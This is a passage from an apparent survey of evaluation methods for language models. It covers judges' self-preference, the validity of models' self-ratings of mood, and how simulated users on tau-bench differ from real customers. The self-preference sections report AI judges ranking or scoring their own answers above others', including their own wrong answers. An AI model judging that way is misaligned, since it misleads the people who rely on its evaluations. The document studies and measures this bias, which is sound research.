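The last three terms adjust for strict judges, models that choose well and differences between selections. The coefficient β measures the self-preference that remains. It was +0.181 with all ten judges, but +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores.

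Leaving out two judges is a big change, but it is justified because the model assumes that a weak selection loses the same number of points with every judge. A judge that scores nearly everything 5 or 6 doesn't mark down weak selections, whether its own or others', and its leniency toward its own selections pushes β up.

Some judges may well overrate their own selections while others underrate theirs. Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. The average effect was again not clearly different from zero, but the effects varied by about half a point from judge to judge.

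### Medical answers ranked by their authors

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in every judge they tested. Eight models answered 620 questions that American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then acted as a judge, and ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst without seeing who had written them. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues calculated:

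rank bias = average place given by the other seven judges − place given by the judge that wrote it

A positive number means the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Both terms are for the same answer, so writing well doesn't raise a model's number. The average was 1.22 places. The table below gives each judge's result, with the places calculated from the published win rates and rank biases.

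| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other judges gave them | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

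GPT-5.6 Sol has the largest bias. It usually ranked its own answers first or second, while the other judges ranked them about average. Claude Opus 5 seems far less biased, but the other judges ranked its answers second on average, so its rank bias could be about 1 at most. Rank bias is therefore a poor way to compare judges whose answers differ a lot in quality.

Whether a model seems to favor its own answers also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on the 0-to-5 scale, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge is strict overall and scores the other answers even lower than its own.

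The bias was similar when the judges had no scoring criteria (1.26 places, from 100 of the questions). In 200 simulated consultations, where the judges ranked whole conversations between a doctor and a patient, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

### Why these results clash

Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference, while Ansari and colleagues found it in all eight judges. Both used much the same comparison, testing whether a judge rates its own work higher than expected, given how it rates other work and how other judges rate the same work. The statistics are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, and a more likely explanation is what the judges were reading.

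Unlike a selection of story elements, a medical answer contains its author's prose, with a particular length, layout, tone and way of arguing. A model that writes in a certain way may have learned in training that good answers look like that. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better, so the judges respond to more than medical content. Every judge of an answer sees the same length, but some may favor length more than others. If an answer's author and judge share such preferences, this would produce rank bias even if the judge didn't recognize the answer as its own.

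Style can't be the whole explanation, though. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-oss-120B when it judged news summaries of equal length, some of them its own, even though it could have recognised its own phrasing. But when Pombal and colleagues asked the same model to judge code, its ratio was about 6. Summaries of one article mostly repeat the same facts, while writing a program requires deciding what will work.

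A medical answer also contains beliefs. Suppose a doctor asks which of two drugs to try first, and one model recommends drug A while the other seven recommend drug B. When the first model acts as judge, it ranks its own answer first because it rates A as correct, and the other judges rank that answer last. The first model's rank bias is large even if A is the better drug and that model is the only accurate judge of the eight.

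The rank bias of 1.22 places therefore measures disagreement with other models, and we don't know how much of it is error. Doctors could help determine this by ranking the same answers, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review. The model judges agreed fairly well on which models were best and worst, so differing judgments about drugs are unlikely to explain a gap as large as Sol's three places, unless Sol judges medical questions very differently from the other models.

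Roytburg and colleagues had the correct answers to many of their questions, and their replacement test removes much of the effect of shared belief, because a judge that accepts a false claim will accept it from another model too. This is probably why most of the self-preference disappeared in their test but not in the medical rankings. Their judges were also older, and the larger models in their data tended to have more surplus self-preference, so the test needs repeating with models like GPT-5.6.

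Someone comparing chatbots may not care which explanation is right. If the judge's own model is among the chatbots, that model benefits from sharing the judge's beliefs and taste as well as from being recognized. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a developer with no chatbot in the comparison, or several judges from different developers. For someone who wants a judge to catch mistakes, even the part of the effect that Roytburg and colleagues subtract is a problem. Qwen2.5-72B failed to reject most of its own wrong answers, and accepting many wrong answers from other models too doesn't make it a much better judge.

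### Telling a judge that the work is its own

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues added labels to the story selections. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally when it wasn't told who had made them. Each pair had one of the judge's own selections and one from another model. They then showed the judge each selection on its own, labeled as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", with half of the labels false.

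The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, from about 4.5 to 4.9. It had the same effect on selections that the judge hadn't made. Who had actually made a selection had almost no effect on its score, but that follows from the design, since Chae and colleagues had picked selections that the judge already rated equally.

All ten judges scored work labelled as their own higher than work labelled as another model's. The 0.43 came partly from raised scores for "own" work and partly from lowered scores for "another" model's, relative to unlabelled work. Six judges did both. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly raised their scores for "own" work but did not clearly lower them for "another" model's, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "another" model's. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label.

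The effect was weaker and less uniform on research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Labels with model names have less consistent effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave filenames such as "Document_from_Claude.md" and "Document_from_Gemini.md" to four documents he had written. Three judges scored writing quality from 0 to 10, 152 times for each document and label. Replacing a rival model's name with that of the judge's own family changed the average score by −0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon.

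The effects on single documents were much larger than these small averages. Sonnet scored an economics exam answer 0.75 points higher with the Claude label than with the rival labels, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. The repetitions make the figures precise for these four documents, but four are too few to establish a label's average effect. Popov also found some preference for the judge's own model family in a second study, which used 90 texts written by models.

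How the judge receives the file also affects its scores. When the prompt contained the exam answer and its filename, Sonnet gave 3.56 without a model name and 4.25 with the Claude label. When Popov ran the same test through Anthropic's software, the scores were 5.57 and 5.58. With an uploaded file, they were 4.77 and 4.49, so the label seemed to lower the score.

For 200 of their medical questions, Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer. The average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. If self-preference depended on knowing the author, the bias should have risen.

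This doesn't contradict the results on story selections. The label "your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's, while "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge recognizes that name as its own, and models may not recognize their exact version. A judge may also react to a rival's name because of what it has learned about that rival. The medical judges also ranked eight full answers side by side, which gave them far more information than a single list of story elements with no obvious right score.

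### Hiding who wrote the answer

Removing labels is easy and should prevent the effect that Chae and colleagues found. It is harder when a model revises its own draft in a conversation, because the conversation shows who wrote the draft. A tester could avoid this by having the model judge the draft in a new conversation that doesn't mention its source.

Removing labels solves only part of the problem, since most of the studies above found self-preference in judges that saw no names. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the text as well. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, in both orders. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

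Mahbub and Feng first replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges became less likely to identify the answer as their own and more likely to pick the correct answer. To check whether the new words had made the answer worse, they also showed the altered answers to judges that hadn't written them. Those judges changed their preferences much less, and human raters found the two versions equally good.

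Next they tried to remove the difference in style completely by having each judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words. The judges then identified their own answers more often, and favoured their own wrong answers more often, even though both answers should have looked familiar.

Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that, with no difference in style left, the judges chose the answer whose content they agreed with, which was usually their own. If so, rewording cannot remove self-preference completely, because a judge would still rely on its own view of what is correct.

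To separate the two influences, they had the other model write the explanation for the judge's chosen option, and had the judge write the explanation for the other model's option. The three stronger judges became more willing to accept the other model's correct option when it came with an explanation they had written. The two weaker judges became less accurate. So style influences the stronger judges, sometimes enough to change their original choice.

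Some of this evidence is open to Davidson's objection. Among the judges' wrong answers, claiming an answer as their own correlated with preferring it at 0.63, but a judge that claims whatever it agrees with would produce the same correlation. The judges seem to have done this in the rewriting experiment. The synonym test is better evidence for recognition, because the synonyms did not change the content of the answers.

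Roytburg and colleagues ran their replacement test on the same set of questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B had no surplus for their own wrong answers, while Llama 4 Scout had a 6.5-point surplus. These results fit Mahbub and Feng's finding that only the three stronger judges had a harmful self-preference. They also suggest that much of what disguising answers seems to correct in weaker judges was never self-preference.

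Other changes to the procedure have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues had biased judges compare answers on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and pick the answer that won on most of them. This reduced the judges' bias score by 31.5% on average. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step helped in some cases but seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

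### What a model's ratings of itself measure

Besides asking a judge whether it wrote a text, researchers ask models to rate their own confidence, mood or wellbeing with a number. Some developers include these ratings in their assessments of new models. A rating is useful only if it depends on the state it is meant to describe.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, checked such ratings against measurements taken inside eight models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy it was "right now", and then removed the question so that it couldn't affect later turns. They asked in the same way about interest, focus and impulsivity. Instead of taking a single digit, they weighted each one by its probability:

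rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

Martorell and Bianchi used probes for the internal measurement, which resemble the directions in Armstrong's survey experiments. They had a model answer neutral questions under instructions to be happy and then to be sad, and compared its average internal numbers in the two cases. The probe score measures how far a later reply leans towards the happy side. The score may only reflect a cheerful tone, and Martorell and Bianchi take no position on whether models have experiences. But when they shifted a model's internal numbers along a probe's direction, an outside judge usually noticed the expected change in its replies.

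The ratings had little relation to the probe scores of the reply just before the question. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell. The rating had a clear positive link with the earlier probe score in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, but even in those 13, the probe score explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average.

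The link was stronger when they took the probe score after the question, just before the model answered. It was then clear in 19 combinations, where it explained 13.6% of the variation. But the question itself had moved the probe score by about three standard deviations, compared with the same point after an ordinary message from the user. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far.

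So the rating mostly reflects the model's state after someone asks for a rating, which isn't what the person asking wants to know. At that point the model is also preparing the rating, so the probe may partly detect the rating rather than any mood.

Pushing a model along the direction for happiness tended to raise its happiness rating, and pushes of this kind had the expected effect in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the ratings weren't specific to the states they were meant to measure. A rating was more closely linked to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and chance alone would give about 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for happiness.

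When a model rated itself as happier, it also tended to rate the user as happier. This correlation was almost as strong as the one between its ratings of itself and of "the assistant". The ratings may therefore reflect the mood of the conversation more than anything particular to the model.

Larger models did no better at matching the state before the question, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters, and Martorell and Bianchi used compressed versions of all eight. They also used one wording per state and didn't let the models reason first. They cite other research suggesting that models have some access to their own workings. In some studies, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, and in others, advanced models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal numbers. A model could have such abilities and still rate its own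 state poorly on a scale from 0 to 9.

Wording also affects these reports. Martorell and Bianchi cite Tagliabue and Dung (2025), who found that models answered a wellbeing questionnaire differently when the questions were rephrased without changing their meaning. Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that models gave more socially desirable answers when they could infer that someone was assessing them.

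Anyone who uses a model's ratings of itself should at least try several wordings and ask the model the same question about the user. If its rating of itself rises and falls with its rating of the user, the self-rating is probably weak evidence about the model. None of these experiments asked a judge to rate its own bias. Testers can instead measure self-preference from the judge's verdicts, by replacing its wrong answers with another model's or by having other judges rank the same work.

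## Simulated users compared with real users

Researchers can't check a simulated user against an answer key, because a customer can ask for a refund in many reasonable ways. They can instead repeat a test with real people in place of the simulated user, keeping the agent, the tasks and the scoring rule the same. If the agent then succeeds less often, by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the users.

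Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with real users on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests to a shop or an airline. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read a task's instruction, played the customer in a chat window and then filled in a survey. Each of three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Comparing the groups with each other provides a human baseline. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers, and the agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

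The agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the agent in an "easy mode".

The human participants were also playing a role, since none of them had actually bought a faulty air purifier. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 check every session and dropped those it judged careless or out of character. A researcher also checked 51 sessions and judged 40 of them good. GPT-5 rejected 6 of those 40, so the human sample may lack some odd but genuine behaviour.

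### Four differences in behaviour

Zhou and colleagues searched the users' messages for telltale words and patterns, which they grouped into communication style, information, clarification and reactions to errors.

The simulators wrote longer and more polite messages than people did. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used a word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. When the agent in one task asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o put the same details into full sentences that began with "Sure!"

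Simulated users also tend to give more details at once than real users do. A typical simulated customer opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real customer might only mention a return "under Sarah". An agent that gets everything at the start doesn't have to work out what is missing.

Some simulators express doubt more often than real users, and others less often. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, while UserLM-8b, a model trained to act as a user, hedged in only 3%. When a human participant wanted to swap a luggage set for a red one, they asked once whether that was possible. Given the same task, GPT-4o wrote about possibly being cursed with bad luck and about crossing its fingers.

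Simulated users tend to cooperate when something goes wrong, whereas real users complain. In one airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human participant answered "Wrong reservation", and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised, asked for help in finding the right booking and moved on to another request. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a τ-bench simulator also can't give up, because its instructions tell it to end the conversation only when it has reached its goal.

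The evidence on reactions is the weakest of the four. Zhou and colleagues counted certain words in all messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. They treated "instead" as a sign of a changed plan, so their count would include the participant who wanted the luggage "in red instead". By this measure, GPT-4o changed plan in 19% of messages, compared with 8% for people. But in a smaller trial with 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed plan less often than people did.

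### Ratings and the pass/fail score

Some testers also ask the simulated user how satisfied it was. To see whether such ratings are useful, Zhou and colleagues had models fill in the participants' survey for the same conversations. They looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. Its ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale for the agent's overall performance and by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

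Part of the difference may come from the chat window, which showed participants some of the agent's intermediate steps. Several said these steps made the agent's replies look long-winded. Even so, a company that relied on GPT-5.1's ratings would think its customers were much happier than they really were.

τ-bench's own pass/fail score did no better at predicting what people thought. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the score marked as failures. In 33% of those it marked as passes, they said that the agent had failed or had only partly succeeded. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same for passes and failures.

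The participants weren't necessarily right when they disagreed with the score. A customer can't see the shop's database, so an agent that refunds the wrong card and says "done" will look successful. A participant may also forget one of the requests in the instruction. The agent then fails even if it does everything the participant asked for, because the final database is missing a change. In other conversations, an agent correctly passes for refusing a request the rules forbid, but the customer still leaves without a refund. Because the score and the survey measure different things, a tester who cares about both has to collect both.

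### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their results in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. For each behaviour they compare the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A behaviour scores 100 when the figures for simulated and real users are equal. GPT-4o scores 48 on politeness (49% against 15.3% for real users) and 7 on short messages (1% against 29%). Averaging these scores within each of the four groups of behaviours gives one score per group.

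The fifth score, for ratings, is 100 minus the average gap between the model's survey answers and people's, as a percentage of the scale. The sixth is for outcomes. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty. For each band, they measure the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. The score is 100 minus this average, called the expected calibration error, in percentage points. Measuring each band separately keeps opposite errors from cancelling. A simulator that made easy tasks 10 points too easy and hard tasks 10 points too hard might give the right overall success rate, but its calibration error would be 10.

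The index is the plain average of the six scores. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31 simulators, it is:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 74.3 + 88.1) / 6 = 76.0

People score 92.7 when one group is compared with the others.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Outcomes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
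| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 66.1 | 62.1 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 60.3 |

An average like this can hide the score that matters most to a tester. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a lower index than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it is the better choice of the two for estimating how often an agent will succeed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the agent's success rates were as close to the human ones as one group of people's were to another's. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they were off by 34 points on average, 26 more than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That extra error lowers GPT-3.5 Turbo's index by only about 4 points, and its higher scores for style, clarification and reactions more than make up for the loss.

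The index also falls when simulated users have habits that probably have no effect on the agent. In the 50-task trial, GPT-5-mini put a dash in 59% of its messages, while people put one in 1.7% of theirs. A mismatch that large lowers the index by about two points, but a dash is unlikely to stop an agent from finding a booking. The index doesn't reflect some other faults, because the behaviour scores compare averages over all conversations. A simulator whose customers were all mildly polite could match a population in which some people are effusive and others are rude.

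The human score for ratings looks too high. A score of 97.4 means an average gap of 2.6% of the scale, but neighbouring answers on a five-point question are 25% apart. To reach that score, two strangers who had separate conversations with the agent would need to give identical answers about nine times out of ten. Zhou and colleagues may have compared group averages here, which would make people look more consistent than they are. The conclusion would still hold, because people would have an index of about 89 even if their ratings score were as low as DeepSeek's.

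### Four countries and two varieties of American English

All of Zhou and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, and 89% said English was their main language. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues asked whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands.

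Each person completed four of 18 τ-bench shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the 18, Seshadri and colleagues ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user. They took three tasks that the agent never passed, three that it passed once, and so on up to three that it passed all five times. The simulated success rate on the set is therefore exactly 50%. The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age band recruited in every country.

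| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences between countries could be chance, but the difference within the United States is much better established. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, though that group had only 22 AAVE speakers.

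The simulated success rate of 50% was almost exactly right for the white participants but 11 points too high for the Black participants. The study can't show how much of this gap comes from dialect, because all its AAVE speakers were Black and all its Standard American English speakers were white.

Seshadri and colleagues also tested the same agent with different simulated users. On all 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulated user and its agent at the same time could mistake this nearly nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

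### Do simulators make tasks easier?

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators inflate the agent's success, but Seshadri and colleagues report that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderately difficult ones. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with the simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed three times out of five.

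The two results are compatible. Over all 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American users and 50% of the time with simulated users, so simulation inflated the success rate here too, by about five points. The size and even the direction of the overall error depend on how many hard tasks a benchmark contains.

The result for hard tasks is also partly built into the design. Seshadri and colleagues define the hardest tasks as those with no simulated successes, so real users could only match or exceed the simulated success rate. Some tasks probably fell into this group by chance. If an agent passes a task 20% of the time, it will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 30.8%, but a fresh set of simulated runs would have shown how much it explains. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the tasks with an instruction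 to be less polite, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level.

The overstatement on moderate tasks is more convincing. Luck could have raised or lowered a task's score to three passes out of five, so it gives no reason to expect a 21-point drop with people. Still, there were only three such tasks.

The reason agents succeed less often with real users is less clear. Zhou and colleagues argue that real users are vaguer and less patient, and that this exposes the agent's weaknesses. But when Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, they found the agent alone at fault in 22 of the simulated failures and 11 of the human ones, and the user alone at fault in 18 and 28 respectively. Applied to the overall failure rates, these figures suggest that the agent's mistakes alone caused roughly 24% of the simulated conversations and 13% of the human ones to fail. In that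 study, then, real users lowered the success rate mostly by making more mistakes themselves.

Some of those mistakes would probably not happen in a real shop. Someone paid to act out a paragraph of instructions may well miss a sentence, but a customer with a kettle to return doesn't forget that they wanted to return it. But real customers may also be angrier and less clear than paid participants. So 63.6% is a better estimate of success with customers than 77.8%, though the true figure could be higher or lower.

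### Asking a simulator to be more human

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a real user with a new prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share with hedging rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the calibration error grew from 18 points to 29. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

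Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Asking GPT-4o to be less polite reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

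A simulator that sounds more human also does not always produce more realistic results. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of Zhou and colleagues' human conversations to test several ways of giving a simulator a persona. One method made Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite much harder for a judge to tell from a person, but the error in the agent's success rate grew from 21 points to 34. Kantharuban and Mueller advise testers to measure outcomes directly. A single measure can also fail to detect that a simulated user is pursuing the wrong goal, according to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026).

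### Models trained to act as users

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model to simulate users instead of prompting an existing one. Developers normally train a chatbot to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but this model, UserLM-8b, was trained to write the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation. UserLM-8b learned to produce the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker when the real user had stopped writing.

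"Flipping the Dialogue" argues that a better assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. An assistant should be complete, clear and willing to follow the other party's lead, whereas users leave things out, phrase requests badly and stick to what they came for. More training as an assistant therefore strengthens the wrong habits for simulating users. In one test, the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's question and asked the user for it. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time and otherwise started answering. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in its role 80% of the time, and UserLM-8b, a model trained to simulate users, did so 94% of the time.

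Zhou and colleagues' results support the view that more capable models do not always make better simulated users. Gemini 2.0 Flash has an index of 74.7, higher than the far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro (61.7), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (66.0) scores higher than Claude Opus 4 (59.2). OpenAI was the only developer whose more capable models tended to make better simulated users.

Naous and colleagues then had UserLM-8b bring maths and programming problems to GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 57.4%, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. They take the lower score to be more realistic, but the experiment can't show this because no people attempted the same problems. UserLM-8b also often added demands that weren't in the task and gave less of the necessary information than the other simulators did, which would lower any assistant's score whether or not real people leave out as much.

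On the User-Sim Index, all four models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored below the best general-purpose models. CoSER-8B scored 67.2, UserLM-8b 62.0, HumanLike-7B 59.8 and HumanLM-opinion 46.9. The agent also succeeded less often with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated role-play instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

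Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model no bigger than these four, scored 69.5, so small size can't be the whole reason. HumanLike-7B, the same model with extra training to sound human, scored almost ten points lower. The extra training seems to have made it worse, at least for this job.

A more likely explanation is that the models had been trained for a different task. *HumanLM* (2026) was built to reproduce people's responses to everyday problems, political blogs and chatbots. UserLM-8b was trained on one-line summaries, such as a customer's general aim, while a τ-bench instruction is a detailed script full of names and order numbers. This difference may have led UserLM-8b to copy from the script, so that it put 4.8 identifiers in each message, compared with 2.6 for people.

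The gap between simulated and real users also depends on the setup. Zhou and colleagues found a calibration error of 14 points for UserLM-8b, so its overall success rate was at most 14 points from the human one. Kantharuban and Mueller used the same agent and many of the same human conversations, and found a gap of 39 points.

Later results suggest that training can work when it includes the right tasks. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model on human conversations, users' explanations of why they wrote what they did, and customer-support scenarios in which it practised 13 awkward habits, such as changing requirements halfway through. The model beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the User-Sim Index.

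Phan and colleagues also report that an agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when those three general models played the user, and 63.6% of the time with people. With every purpose-built simulator they tested, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with people. They name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but Zhou and colleagues found the same 63.6% for GPT-5.2 with people. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap between simulated and real users comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

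### Which conclusions simulation can support

Zhou and colleagues still defend simulated users as fast, repeatable and useful for broad comparisons of models. The first two claims are easy to accept, but the third needs evidence that simulated users rank agents correctly. Neither τ-bench study can provide it, because each tested only one agent with real people. The ranking could be correct even if every score were wrong, for example if simulators inflated them all by 14 points.

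In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared nine assistants using 909 conversations with 107 people. In each conversation, a person worked with one assistant to solve a maths problem or write a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and another copy of GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the assistants. For some simulated users, the prompt included a profile of a particular person, with details such as how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification.

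Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings within 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one difficulty level or document type. They compared the human and simulated ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Adding profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a human one.

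For single conversations the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.33, so a simulated user poorly predicts how a particular person will feel. People's ratings are also hard to predict in general, since two people who discussed the same topic with the same assistant gave different ratings 78.5% of the time.

In maths, the simulated and human rankings of the nine assistants correlated at 0.88. For documents, the correlation was only 0.37, largely because people had rated seven of the nine between 8.45 and 8.82. Simulation still identified Phi-3 medium, which people rated far below the rest, but couldn't put the good assistants in order.

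Even these figures may slightly overstate how well the simulator matches real users. Dou and colleagues took each profile from the conversation that the simulator was then asked to re-create, and the profiles include details such as how frustrated the person seemed. A profile could therefore reveal how well the assistant had done, but a new assistant has no earlier conversations from which to take such profiles.

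Simulated users are probably most useful for finding faults. If a simulated customer states a request clearly and the agent cancels the wrong order, it makes little difference that the customer was a model. A tester should still read the failed conversations, since the simulated user may have caused the failure. Simulation can also support a claim that one agent is much better than another, if both faced the same simulated user and the result holds with several other simulated users. It can't establish how often an agent will succeed with real customers, how satisfied they will be or whether some groups will get worse service.

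Supporting those claims requires human participants, but not for every task. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full comparison with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each subject area to see whether the ranking stays the same. At Dou and colleagues' prices, 200 human conversations would cost about $1,200 and estimate an agent's success rate to within about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the 14-point inflation in τ-bench, but not to distinguish two agents that are five points apart.

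## Simulated survey respondents and experimental subjects compared with people

Testers use simulated users to learn about an agent, whereas researchers use simulated respondents for their answers. Researchers check the simulated answers against real people's answers to the same questions, and the two sets can match in four ways. Suppose a council surveys simulated residents about a planned bus lane. Their answers may match real residents' answers on the share who support the lane, which is a population average, or on what one particular resident says. They may also match on how two opinions are related, such as whether supporters of the lane also accept higher parking charges. If the council runs an experiment, the answers may match on how much a leaflet raises support, which is a treatment effect.

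A simulation can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. In this invented example, four residents answer two questions:

| Resident | Bus lane, real | Bus lane, simulated | Parking charge, real | Parking charge, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dan | No | No | No | Yes |

Half of the real residents and half of the simulated ones support each measure, so both simulated averages are exactly right. But every real resident who supports the bus lane also supports the parking charge, while in the simulation support for one is unrelated to support for the other. The simulated answers match the real ones in four of eight cases, which is no better than chance.

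A simulation can estimate a treatment effect correctly even when its averages are wrong, because the effect is the difference between two averages. If the simulation overstates support by ten points both among people who read a leaflet and among people who didn't, the errors cancel.

### Population averages

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2022) and had good results on voting. Simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 in three presidential elections, but the method failed for independents. This was a fairly easy test, because the prompts included each person's party and ideology, and most partisans vote for their own party.

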